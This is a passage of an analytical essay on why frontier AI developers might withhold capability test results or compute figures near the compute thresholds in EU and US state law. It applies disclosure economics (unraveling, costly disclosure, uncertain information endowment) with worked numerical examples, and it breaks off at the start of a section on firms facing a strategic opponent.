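# When AI developers will withhold capability information near regulatory lines

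## Compute lines, capability lines and the facts developers can keep to themselves

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. The European Union and three American states now have laws that put extra duties on a developer once the computing used to train a model passes a set amount. That figure is in the developer's own records, and outsiders can usually only estimate it. The developer is also the first to know how a model did on tests of dangerous abilities, which models it uses internally without selling them, and what has gone wrong. It has to hand over some of this information, but it can choose whether to publish much of the rest. A company near a legal threshold may have reasons to withhold information that a company far from the threshold doesn't have.

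### Compute, tests and paperwork

Training a language model means feeding it text and adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts the text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is written as a power of ten, so 10^26 operations is ten times as many as 10^25. A chip that does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need more than 6,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, while 20,000 of them would need about 116 days.

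During pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns from raw text, and engineers track its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. In this stage the model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good attempts. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this later stage is the one that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. So loss and compute are separate facts about a model, and neither directly measures what the finished product can do.

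Developers measure what a model can do with tests called capability evaluations. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes the ones that matter most for safety, which check whether a model gives meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons, helps with cyberattacks, or can act on its own beyond human control. A score depends partly on the model and partly on the tester. Someone who gives the model good tools, many attempts and careful instructions will see more of its ability than someone who types in the question once. This effort is called elicitation, and because of it a score is closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than to an exact measurement.

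In its safety framework, a developer sets capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous ability that would worry it, and decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. OpenAI's framework, updated in April 2025, has "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's has five "Critical Capability Levels". Anthropic's original framework, from September 2023, borrowed the idea of numbered safety levels from biology laboratories. When the developer later releases a model, it also publishes a system card describing the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards it added. Government testers in Britain and the United States also examine some models before release, but by agreement with the developers.

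### Why the laws count operations

Legislators mostly chose to regulate compute rather than dangerous capabilities themselves because compute is much easier to administer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is a guide to a model's loss, capabilities and risks. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that officials can detect and count compute, and that the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. A developer also knows before training begins roughly how many operations it will use, and therefore whether the rules will apply. Capabilities can't be tested until the model exists, and two honest testers can disagree about the result.

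Compute becomes a less accurate proxy for capability over time because engineers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times fewer each year. Even at the slowest rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. At the fastest rate, that drop would take about seven months.

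Models can also make up for less training by computing more while they answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. None of the existing lines counts the computing spent on answers. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 operations. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN took this as bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute.

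Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, passing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission can also classify a model by what it can do, and it can change the number. The American state laws define a frontier model by compute alone. They require published risk assessments only for models over the compute line, so those provisions leave a developer that builds a strong model with less compute free to publish its test scores or withhold them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and urged policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the value.

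### Where the lines are

| Who sets the line | Where it lies | What crossing it brings |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 operations | Presumption of "systemic risk", duty to notify the Commission |
| California | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million of yearly revenue | Reports with each new model, incident reports; for large developers, a published safety framework |
| New York, from January 2027 | Same two lines | Similar duties, with a shorter deadline for incidents |
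| Illinois, in stages from January 2027 | Same two lines | Similar duties, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers |
| The developers themselves | A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's "High" | Safeguards that the company set for itself |

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, uses a compute threshold for models and a revenue threshold for companies. A start-up that uses investors' money to train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish some basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also produce a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments.

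New York now has nearly the same law as California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), though these don't start until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) gives auditors the unredacted versions of what the company publishes and bars the company from tying their fee to the audit's result.

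Few models are over these lines yet. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 operations as of June 2025, and far fewer above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the European line by the end of 2028. If the forecast is roughly right, many more companies will soon have to consider which side of a line they are on.

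### What can stay private, and from whom

Before a big training run starts, the developer already knows its expected start and end dates, the number of operations it should take, where the computers are, and roughly how capable the model should be. Belfield (2025) argues in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that disclosing this would therefore be little burden, since the paperwork would cost a tiny fraction of the training run. That seems right, so a developer's reluctance to share these facts has more to do with who will read them than with the cost of disclosure.

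Compute makes up a large part of a model's cost, so a competitor who learns how much a developer used learns something about the developer's costs and how good the model is likely to be. Belfield observes that the length of a training run, its compute, the size of the dataset and the expected capability should be consistent, so officials can check one against the others. But this also means that a developer who wants to keep one of these facts secret has a reason to withhold others, since a reader who knows three of the four can make a decent guess at the last.

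Models that a company keeps in-house are even harder for outsiders to see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the world can't see what is going on in AI companies, and proposes that they publish, among other things, how they divide their computing power between uses. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU's act may nevertheless cover models that a company never releases.

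Incidents are different because the law often gives regulators information about them without making it public. The bill text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws.

The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers before any of the laws in the table applied to them, so it gives some idea of what developers publish when little forces them to. Bommasani and colleagues report average scores for openness of 47% on risks, 31% on what developers do to reduce those risks, and 15% on how people use the models and the effects of that use.

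People want different things from a developer's capability results. Suppose a new model scores very high on a test of breaking into computer systems. A customer who wants its own software checked for holes sees a better product. Investors see sales, and perhaps lawsuits. A competitor learns what is now possible and how far behind it is. A regulator sees grounds for closer oversight, and a member of the public whose hospital runs on old software has reason to worry. The score may also cross a threshold in the developer's own framework, which then commits the company to safeguards that take money and time. A low score would reassure the regulator and disappoint the customer. Because the same score is good news to some people and bad news to others, a simple rule that companies publish good news and bury bad news can't predict whether a developer will disclose it.

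When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it classed the reasoning version as "High" capability in biology, which both advertised the model's ability and warned of its risk. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss in November 2026, he wrote that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage.

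Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by disclosing information privately to one audience. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risks or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and said they should share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. This works well for keeping information from competitors, but does not help a developer that wants to keep it from the government. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining powers that include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Economists call the loss from informing competitors a proprietary cost, and the taxes, rules or scrutiny that disclosure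 can bring a political cost.

### Four behaviours that look alike from outside

If a new model has no published score for how much it helps with biological weapons, the developer may have run the test and withheld the result. The state laws permit some withholding, since a developer may redact parts of a required document to protect trade secrets or security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so readers can at least tell that something is missing.

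A developer may also not know whether its model has a capability, because it skipped the test or ran it with too little elicitation for the result to mean much. Outsiders cannot distinguish this from a case where the developer knows and withholds the result. A rule requiring companies to publish their results would not provide the missing information, because there is no meaningful result to publish.

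A developer can also change the model to keep it under a compute line. One that had planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations might stop at 0.95 × 10^26 and avoid the American laws. It might also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and gains much of its ability with far less computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways to keep a capable model under a compute line. The state definitions count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total, but they do not mention the computing that went into the large model from which a small one was distilled. A developer can therefore stay under the line without publishing a false figure. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the motive, because companies often distil models and trim training runs just to save money.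 One model that lands just under a line is weak evidence of avoidance, and a cluster of them would be stronger evidence.

Lastly, the developer may lie by publishing a score it knows to be false. California, New York and Illinois all forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The word "misleading" makes it hard to separate lying from failing to look. A company that tests a model half-heartedly has only failed to look if it says nothing about the result, but it comes much closer to lying if it presents the score as the model's full ability.

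This section covers developers keeping known facts quiet, not finding them out, and adjusting products to stay below a regulatory line. A developer can do any of these without lying, and in many cases without breaking the law. The section discusses lying only where one of these practices begins to involve it.

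## Why silence should give a firm away, and whether it does in practice

Economists have a standard argument that a firm gains nothing by hiding a fact about itself that it could prove. Outsiders know that a firm with good news would have published it, so they take silence as a sign of bad news. The silent firms whose news is least bad then do better by publishing, which makes the remaining silent firms look worse. This process, called unraveling, continues until only the worst firm has no reason to publish. If it worked reliably on AI developers, regulators would have much less need for disclosure rules.

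The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the classic versions in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Milgrom used the example of a salesman and a buyer, and noted that a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator is in the same position as the salesman.

### Five developers and a regulator

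Suppose five developers have each run the same test of how much its new model helps with cyberattacks. Their scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 1 is nearly harmless and 5 is very dangerous. The regulator knows these five scores but not which developer got which. Any developer can publish proof of its score at no cost. The more dangerous the regulator believes a model is, the more closely it supervises the developer, so every developer wants the regulator's estimate of its score to be as low as possible. The regulator believes published scores and assumes that each silent developer has the average score of the silent group.

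| Step | Scores of the silent developers | What the regulator assumes about each | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | Nobody |

At the start, the regulator treats every model as a 3. That overstates the danger of the models that scored 1 and 2, so their developers publish. The developer with the 3 has no reason to publish yet, because doing so wouldn't change the regulator's estimate. Once the two lowest scores are public, the average of the silent group rises to 4, so the developer with the 3 publishes too. That raises the average to 4.5, and the developer with the 4 publishes. The regulator then knows that the last model scored 5, whether or not its developer publishes.

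Real developers wouldn't need to take turns, since each could work through the steps in advance. Milgrom's proof doesn't use these steps. His salesman can leave out any fact and be as vague as he likes, but he can't say anything false. Because he could always reveal everything, he holds something back only if the buyer will then rate the product at least as highly as the full facts would justify. The buyer therefore never underrates a product. But a buyer who understands how the salesman behaves is right on average, and so could overrate some products only by underrating others. The buyer therefore never overrates a product either, and the salesman gains nothing by hiding facts.

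Milgrom calls this buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as unfavourable as possible, and reads vague statements the same way. If the salesman says only that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may conclude that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. An AI developer makes a similar statement when it announces that a model is below a capability threshold but doesn't give the score. A regulator as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer would assume that the model is only just below the threshold.

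Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact he shows. The buyer isn't fooled, but doesn't learn the remaining facts. System cards can have the same problem if a developer has run far more tests than anyone will read about. A careful reader who sees six reassuring results can infer that the other tests went no better than the worst of the six, but not how much worse they went.

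### What has to be true for this to work

For silence to give a firm away, all five developers must have a score, and the regulator must know they do. Milgrom assumes even more, because his buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." Training compute comes fairly close to meeting the first condition, since every developer knows its own figure. Danger scores fit less well because some developers may have skipped the test, and a regulator that assumed the worst about every silent developer would be unfair to them.

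Publishing must also cost the developer less than it gains from a lower estimate. In the example, the developer with the 4 lowers the regulator's estimate by only half a point when it publishes, so even a small cost could stop the process there.

Readers must also be able to check what a firm publishes. Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law could make this possible, and the American state laws against false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk might do something similar for AI. But a capability score depends on how well the test elicits the capability. A developer whose model would score 5 on a thorough test could run a weak one, get a 2 and report it accurately. If regulators suspect that this is common, a developer whose model scored 2 on a thorough test can't easily set itself apart by publishing the score.

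The argument also assumes that every reader agrees on which scores are good. Suppose one developer's model scored 1 on the cyberattack test. That developer sells mainly to security companies, so it wants its model to look more capable. Another developer's model scored 5, but that developer worries mostly about the regulator, so it wants its model to look less capable. If outsiders can't tell which developer has which motive, they will assume a score of 3 for both when both are silent. Publishing would lower the estimate for the first model to 1 and raise the estimate for the second to 5. Neither developer wants that, so both stay silent and the unraveling doesn't happen.

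*Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that something similar can happen with ordinary products that have several attributes customers value differently. For some combinations of tastes, a firm may keep its quality to itself even when disclosure is free, whether the quality is high or low. The problem seems likely to be worse for AI developers, whose customers and regulators can want opposite things from the same score.

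Finally, unraveling requires readers to be sceptical enough about silence. Suppose the regulator adjusts its estimate only halfway from 3, the average of all five developers, towards the true average of the silent group. When 3, 4 and 5 are silent, it assumes 3.5, so the developer with the 3 still publishes. When only 4 and 5 remain, the regulator assumes 3.75 instead of the true average of 4.5. The developer with the 4 would look worse if it published, so it stays silent and unraveling stops. The regulator would have to adjust more than two-thirds of the way for that developer to publish.

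So a moderately trusting regulator still learns which models are fairly safe. It misjudges only the two most dangerous ones, and its largest underestimate is for the model that scored 5.

### Do readers assume the worst?

Sellers often stay silent in practice. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on quality disclosure, covers the failure of unraveling as one of three theoretical issues. Many explanations are possible, so it helps to look at cases where disclosure cost little and the seller certainly had the information.

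A laboratory can come closest to these conditions. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in pairs. One player, the sender, had private information and chose whether to reveal it. The other, the receiver, then acted on what the sender revealed or on the sender's silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas in theory they should have revealed everything except the very worst news.

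The experimenters also asked senders and receivers what they believed, which helps to show where the theory failed. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average, so senders were not hiding bad news out of confusion. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many of them thought too well of senders who had revealed nothing.

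Jin and colleagues say this finding holds "in the absence of repeated feedback", which implies that receivers become more sceptical if they regularly find out what silent senders were hiding. That makes sense, because a receiver who learns that a guess was too generous has a reason to guess lower next time.

People may also avoid a sceptical conclusion because they don't like it. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) ran disclosure games in which the hidden fact was either neutral for the receiver or relevant to their self-image. Receivers were significantly less sceptical when scepticism led to an unflattering conclusion about themselves, but no more sceptical than usual when it led to a flattering one.

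### Salad dressing and restaurant kitchens

Outside the laboratory, nutrition labels are a good test because they are cheap and shoppers can trust them. American food makers could choose whether to print them until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made them compulsory on most foods. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) uses label information and supermarket scanner data to compare salad dressings before and after the change.

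While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the higher-fat dressings did not. As the theory predicts, a shopper could therefore conclude that an unlabelled bottle wasn't low in fat. But the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content. The theory also predicts that the makers of the leaner ones would have labelled them to distinguish them from the fattiest, but they hadn't. When labels became compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly.

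Sales could have fallen even if shoppers had not been naive, because a shopper who correctly assumed that an unlabelled bottle had the average fat content of unlabelled bottles would still have underestimated the fattiest. It is harder to explain why such a varied group stayed unlabelled when the leaner dressings in it could have been labelled at little cost. It would make sense if shoppers inferred little from a missing label, and small costs that don't appear in the data might also explain it. In either case, voluntary disclosure separated the low-fat dressings from the rest but not the fatty from the very fatty. If danger scores followed the same pattern, a regulator would learn which models were safe but not which were the most dangerous.

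Restaurants in Los Angeles County disclosed even less. County inspectors had scored their hygiene for many years, but the restaurants did not post the scores. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county's supervisors voted to introduce grade cards. From January 1998 each restaurant received a card after its next inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. Each city decided whether and when to make posting compulsory, so for part of 1998 some restaurants had to display their cards while others could choose whether to.

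*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no measurable effect on its revenue. Where posting the cards was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and about 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by about 1% for those with a C. Where posting was voluntary, revenue rose by 3.3% for restaurants with an A, but the study found no significant difference between them and restaurants with a B or C.

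If diners had assumed the worst about a missing card, restaurants with poor grades would have suffered whether they posted or not. Jin and Leslie think diners misunderstood the rules. News coverage stressed that posting was compulsory and didn't explain that in many cities it was optional. A diner who saw no card could therefore assume the inspector hadn't come yet. On this account, diners didn't realise the restaurant had a grade to conceal, rather than being too trusting about concealment.

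Average restaurant inspection scores rose by 4.4 points where posting was compulsory and by 3.25 points where it was voluntary. Jin and Leslie caution against taking this small gap as evidence that voluntary disclosure works nearly as well as a mandate, because restaurants in the voluntary cities may have expected posting to become compulsory and started preparing. They don't consider their results strong evidence for or against unraveling.

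The study is best known for another finding, that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by about 20%. That finding is now in serious doubt. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years before the cards were introduced, and that the original method detected nearly the same drop in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their restaurant grading.

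Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply but agreed that the drop was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties, though the fading outbreak seems a simpler explanation. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and inspection scores, the ones that matter for how diners interpret a missing card.

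Restaurants with excellent scores could have made their own posters before 1998, but oddly they didn't. Jin and Leslie suggest that they lacked a standard format. A home-made sign with "94" on it means little to a diner who has never seen another restaurant's score, and nobody notices that the restaurant next door has no sign. AI developers are in much the same position. Each company writes its own capability thresholds and chooses many of its own tests, so a missing score is less conspicuous than it would be if they all reported in a standard format.

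Later research in San Francisco suggests that diners respond to bad news when they don't have to infer it. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores there reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only on the pages of restaurants with poor conditions reduced them by a further 9%. A column about the disclosure experiment on the economics site VoxEU reached a related conclusion, that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

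### What kind of reader is an AI regulator?

An AI regulator has some advantages over a shopper or a diner. The European Union's AI Office deals with few companies, and reading what they publish is part of its job. It knows that the large developers test for dangerous capabilities, because the companies' own safety frameworks depend on those tests. So it is less likely than a diner in Los Angeles to assume that a silent company has nothing to report. It can also demand information, as it did in August 2026.

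The regulator's disadvantage is that it rarely finds out whether its guesses were right. If a developer withholds a score of 5 and nobody ever uses the model for a serious attack, the regulator may go on treating the model as a 3. Even after an attack, investigators may not be able to tell how much the model contributed. In this respect the regulator is most like the laboratory receivers who got no repeated feedback. Many of them were too generous in their guesses when the sender revealed nothing, even though they were playing a game about disclosure and had good reason to wonder why.

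One could reasonably reply that regulators are experts who will watch the same companies for years and learn to discount silence. The laboratory result supports this to some extent, since the lack of scepticism appeared where repeated feedback was missing. Regulators will get some feedback, because developers sometimes publish results late, incidents come to light, and from 2028 auditors in Illinois will see unredacted documents. An official who demands the missing results from several silent companies and finds that most were bad will be more sceptical the next time a company is silent.

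This reply is more convincing for compute than for capabilities. A company that has trained a model can tell an official how much compute it used, and the official can compare that figure with what the company chose to publish. If the official asks about a dangerous capability, the company may answer that it never ran the test, or ran it in a way that doesn't settle the matter. The official then learns little about whether suspicion was justified.

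Developers also learn from repeated dealings with regulators. The senders in the experiment predicted receivers' reactions fairly accurately, and a company that meets the same regulator every few months should be able to judge how much silence the regulator will tolerate. Regulators may also have reasons to prefer the more comfortable interpretation of silence. An agency that has publicly called a company responsible would find it awkward to conclude that the company is hiding a dangerous result. Hagenbach and Saucet studied individuals thinking about themselves, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about officials, but the temptation seems similar.

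A regulator can also suspect that a silent firm has highly capable models and still be unable to do much about it. The five-developer example assumes that a higher estimate of a firm's capability automatically brings closer supervision. The American state laws use compute thresholds instead, so a company below the threshold may lose very little by staying silent, even if regulators suspect it.

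## Disclosure costs, possible ignorance and the regulator's line: when silence survives

Unraveling stops early if publishing a fact costs the firm something, or if readers think a silent firm may not have the fact. Accounting researchers modelled both cases in the 1980s and calculated exactly how many firms stay silent. The readers in these models are rational and judge silent firms correctly on average, so some firms would stay silent even if regulators were never too trusting.

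In both models, each firm has a value x, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and higher values are more favourable to the firm. If the reader is a regulator, x can stand for safety, with 1 for a harmless AI model and 0 for a very dangerous one. As in the five-developer example, firms can't lie, and readers assume that each silent firm has the average value of the silent group.

### When publishing costs something

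Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost, c, that a firm pays only if it publishes and that is the same whatever the news is. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) describes this as a proprietary cost, which employees and others can impose as well as competitors.

Suppose that firms with values below some threshold t stay silent. Their average value is t/2, so readers assume each of them is worth t/2. A firm with value x that publishes is worth x − c, where c is the cost of disclosure. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

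If c is 0.15, the threshold is 0.3 and the lowest 30% of firms stay silent. Readers value each of them at 0.15. Readers undervalue a firm at 0.29 by 0.14, but correcting them would cost 0.15, so it stays silent. A firm at 0.31 publishes because doing so raises its valuation by 0.16, which is more than the cost. With no cost the threshold is 0, as in the unraveling argument. With a cost of 0.5 or more nobody publishes, because even the best firm would be left with no more than 0.5, the value readers assume when everyone is silent.

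Readers can't work out what each silent firm is hiding, because the firm may have bad news or fairly good news that isn't worth the cost of publishing.

The firms as a group lose by publishing. If all of them stayed silent, readers would value each at 0.5. When 70% publish at a cost of 0.15, the average value falls to 0.395, because publishing only moves readers' good opinion from some firms to others. Smith notes in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that a firm would therefore rather commit in advance never to disclose. By the same logic, AI developers could all gain from an industry custom of not publishing some figure, although any developer with good enough news would be tempted to break the custom. Publishing may still benefit society, since a fact that is costly for its owner to reveal may be useful to others.

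Zhu adds that the disclosure cost c may fall with time, which could explain why firms publish some facts late. If c drops from 0.15 to 0.05, the threshold drops from 0.3 to 0.1, and the firms between those two thresholds now publish. Competitors probably learn less from the training compute of a two-year-old AI model than they would have at launch, so a developer might release the figure at that later point.

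Smith reports a common criticism of the model, that the cost ought to depend on the news. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, replaced the fixed cost with a competitor that produces more when it learns that demand is high. In the main version of that example, the firm again publishes everything, because investors and the competitor would both take silence as a sign of low demand. The firm would have earned more by committing to silence beforehand.

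So a benefit to competitors isn't enough to explain silence. Smith thinks it is suitable to assume a constant cost for an auditor's fee, or for disclosing details that help a competitor's technology in a straightforward way. Information about how a developer trained its model seems close to the second case. Researchers have looked for evidence of the size of such costs in the contracts that firms redact and the business segments that they merge.

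### When the firm may not have the fact

In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, publishing is free, but a firm knows its own value only with probability p, and a firm that doesn't know can't prove its ignorance. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the model further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

Suppose 900 of 1,200 firms know their values, so p is 0.75. The 300 that don't know have to stay silent, and their average value is 0.5. Suppose the 300 informed firms with values below one third, which average one sixth, also stay silent. The average value of the 600 silent firms is then one third. An informed firm looks better staying silent if its value is below one third and publishing if its value is above it, so none has a reason to change.

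The general formula comes from the same condition, that the firm at the threshold is worth exactly what readers assume about silent firms:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Rearranging gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, whose positive solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that a firm has the fact (p) | Informed firms that stay silent | All firms that are silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
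|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | lowest 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | lowest 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | lowest 17% | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | lowest 9% | 10% | 90% |

When a few firms really lack the information, many more can conceal it. If only 1% of firms lack it, another 9% have it and stay silent. A regulator would then be right to suspect that nine in ten silent firms are concealing information, but it still couldn't treat any one of them as the worst possible case. Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, calls the silent firms' advantage a "benefit of doubt".

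That benefit shrinks as readers become more certain that the firm knows the fact. Jiang's example is a company approaching the date of its earnings announcement, when investors expect its managers to know the results. Similarly, in the week after training, an AI developer can plausibly say that it hasn't finished testing whether its model can help with biological weapons. Six months after release, the same claim is much harder to believe.

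Bad news from outside can also lead a firm to disclose facts it was withholding. Jung and Kwon suggest that if investors learn bad news independently and managers then reveal that things aren't as bad as feared, the managers had been withholding information. Suppose p is 0.75, so the disclosure threshold is one third, and a firm at 0.25 stays silent. If an outside report then shows that no firm in its industry is worth more than 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.2 and the firm discloses its value. An independent test that found a worrying ability in one AI model could likewise lead developers of similar models to disclose what they had withheld.

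Smith recommends explaining silence by disclosure costs when managers clearly have the information, and by possible ignorance when outsiders can't tell whether they have it, as with a drug company's clinical trials. By that test, disclosure costs more likely explain silence about training compute, and possible ignorance more likely explains silence about dangerous-capability tests. In the possible-ignorance model, managers lack information by accident, but a developer can choose not to test.

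### A regulator that either acts or doesn't

A share price can respond to any small change in what investors believe, but a regulator can often only start closer oversight or leave a company alone. The example below, which is original and uses invented numbers, illustrates how much this difference matters.

In a simple example, 40 of 100 developers are above a regulatory line and 60 are below it. Each developer knows which side it is on and can prove it. The regulator knows how many are on each side but not which ones. Every developer wants to avoid oversight. The regulator acts on any developer that admits to being above the line and leaves alone any that proves it is below. It acts on silent developers only if it thinks the chance that a given one is above the line exceeds its tolerance, which depends on how much it minds troubling companies that are below. Developers above the line gain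 nothing by admitting it, so they stay silent.

Suppose the regulator tolerates up to a 50% chance that a developer is above the line. If all 100 developers are silent, each has a 40% chance of being above it, and the regulator leaves them alone. A developer below the line has no reason to publish, since it already escapes oversight. Universal silence is therefore stable, even though publishing is free and every developer has the information. In the earlier case, where supervision rose steadily with the regulator's estimate of danger, the safest developers published to lower that estimate, but here a lower estimate gains them nothing.

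The same regulator could also end up punishing silence. If developers expect it to act against anyone who stays silent, those below the line will publish unless they have another reason not to, such as a trade secret worth more to them than avoiding oversight. If 30 of the 60 have such a reason, the silent group contains 40 developers above the line and 30 below. A silent developer then has a 57% chance of being above the line, so the regulator does act, as developers expected. If 40 of the 60 have such a reason, the chance is exactly 50%, and the regulator leaves silent developers alone. Punishing silence is therefore stable only if fewer than two thirds of the developers below the line have another reason to stay silent.

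The outcome depends on what developers expect. To get from universal silence to punished silence, 21 developers below the line would have to publish, so that the 40 above it made up just over half of the 79 still silent. None of them wants to go first, since they all currently escape oversight without publishing. The regulator could announce that it will investigate silent developers. If developers believe it, most of those below the line publish, and the investigations fall mainly on those above it. If they don't, the regulator has to investigate all 100 companies to find the 40 above the line, which produces more false alarms than it is willing to accept.

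If the tolerance is 30% instead, the regulator will act even if all 60 developers below the line stay silent, because 40% is already too high. Each of those 60 will therefore publish unless publishing would hurt it more than oversight would.

More generally, let a be the share of developers above the line and τ the tolerance. Punished silence is stable if the share of below-line developers with their own reason to stay quiet is less than a(1 − τ) / ((1 − a)τ).

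| Developers above the line | Regulator's tolerance | If everyone is silent | Punished silence is stable if the share of below-line developers with a reason to stay quiet is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | The regulator does nothing | under 67% |
| 40% | 30% | The regulator acts | any size |
| 10% | 30% | The regulator does nothing | under 26% |

The last row suggests that silence is safest where few companies are over the line. A small developer that has just crossed a compute threshold, among hundreds that haven't, is hard to notice. Silence protects a famous laboratory much less, because a regulator will start by assuming that its newest model is probably above the threshold.

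Developers that never ran a test have the same effect on the result as developers with trade secrets, since they too are below the line and silent. For a capability threshold, missing tests alone might account for the two thirds that make silence safe. This is less likely for a compute threshold, because every developer knows how much compute it used.

A regulator's tolerance should also depend on its powers. If its only option is a long investigation, it will want to be fairly sure that a company is above the line before it starts. If it can demand information, as the EU's AI Office can, then questioning a company that turns out to be below the line is little trouble for either side. Such a regulator can set a much lower tolerance, which gives developers less to gain from silence.

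### Firms that want investors to be impressed

In the illustration, nobody rewards a developer for being capable. *Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent* (Wagenhofer, 1990) studies a firm that wants investors to think highly of it but faces an opponent, such as a competitor or a regulator, that will act against the firm if it thinks the firm's value has reached some level. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) restates the model in a form that makes it easy to put in numbers.

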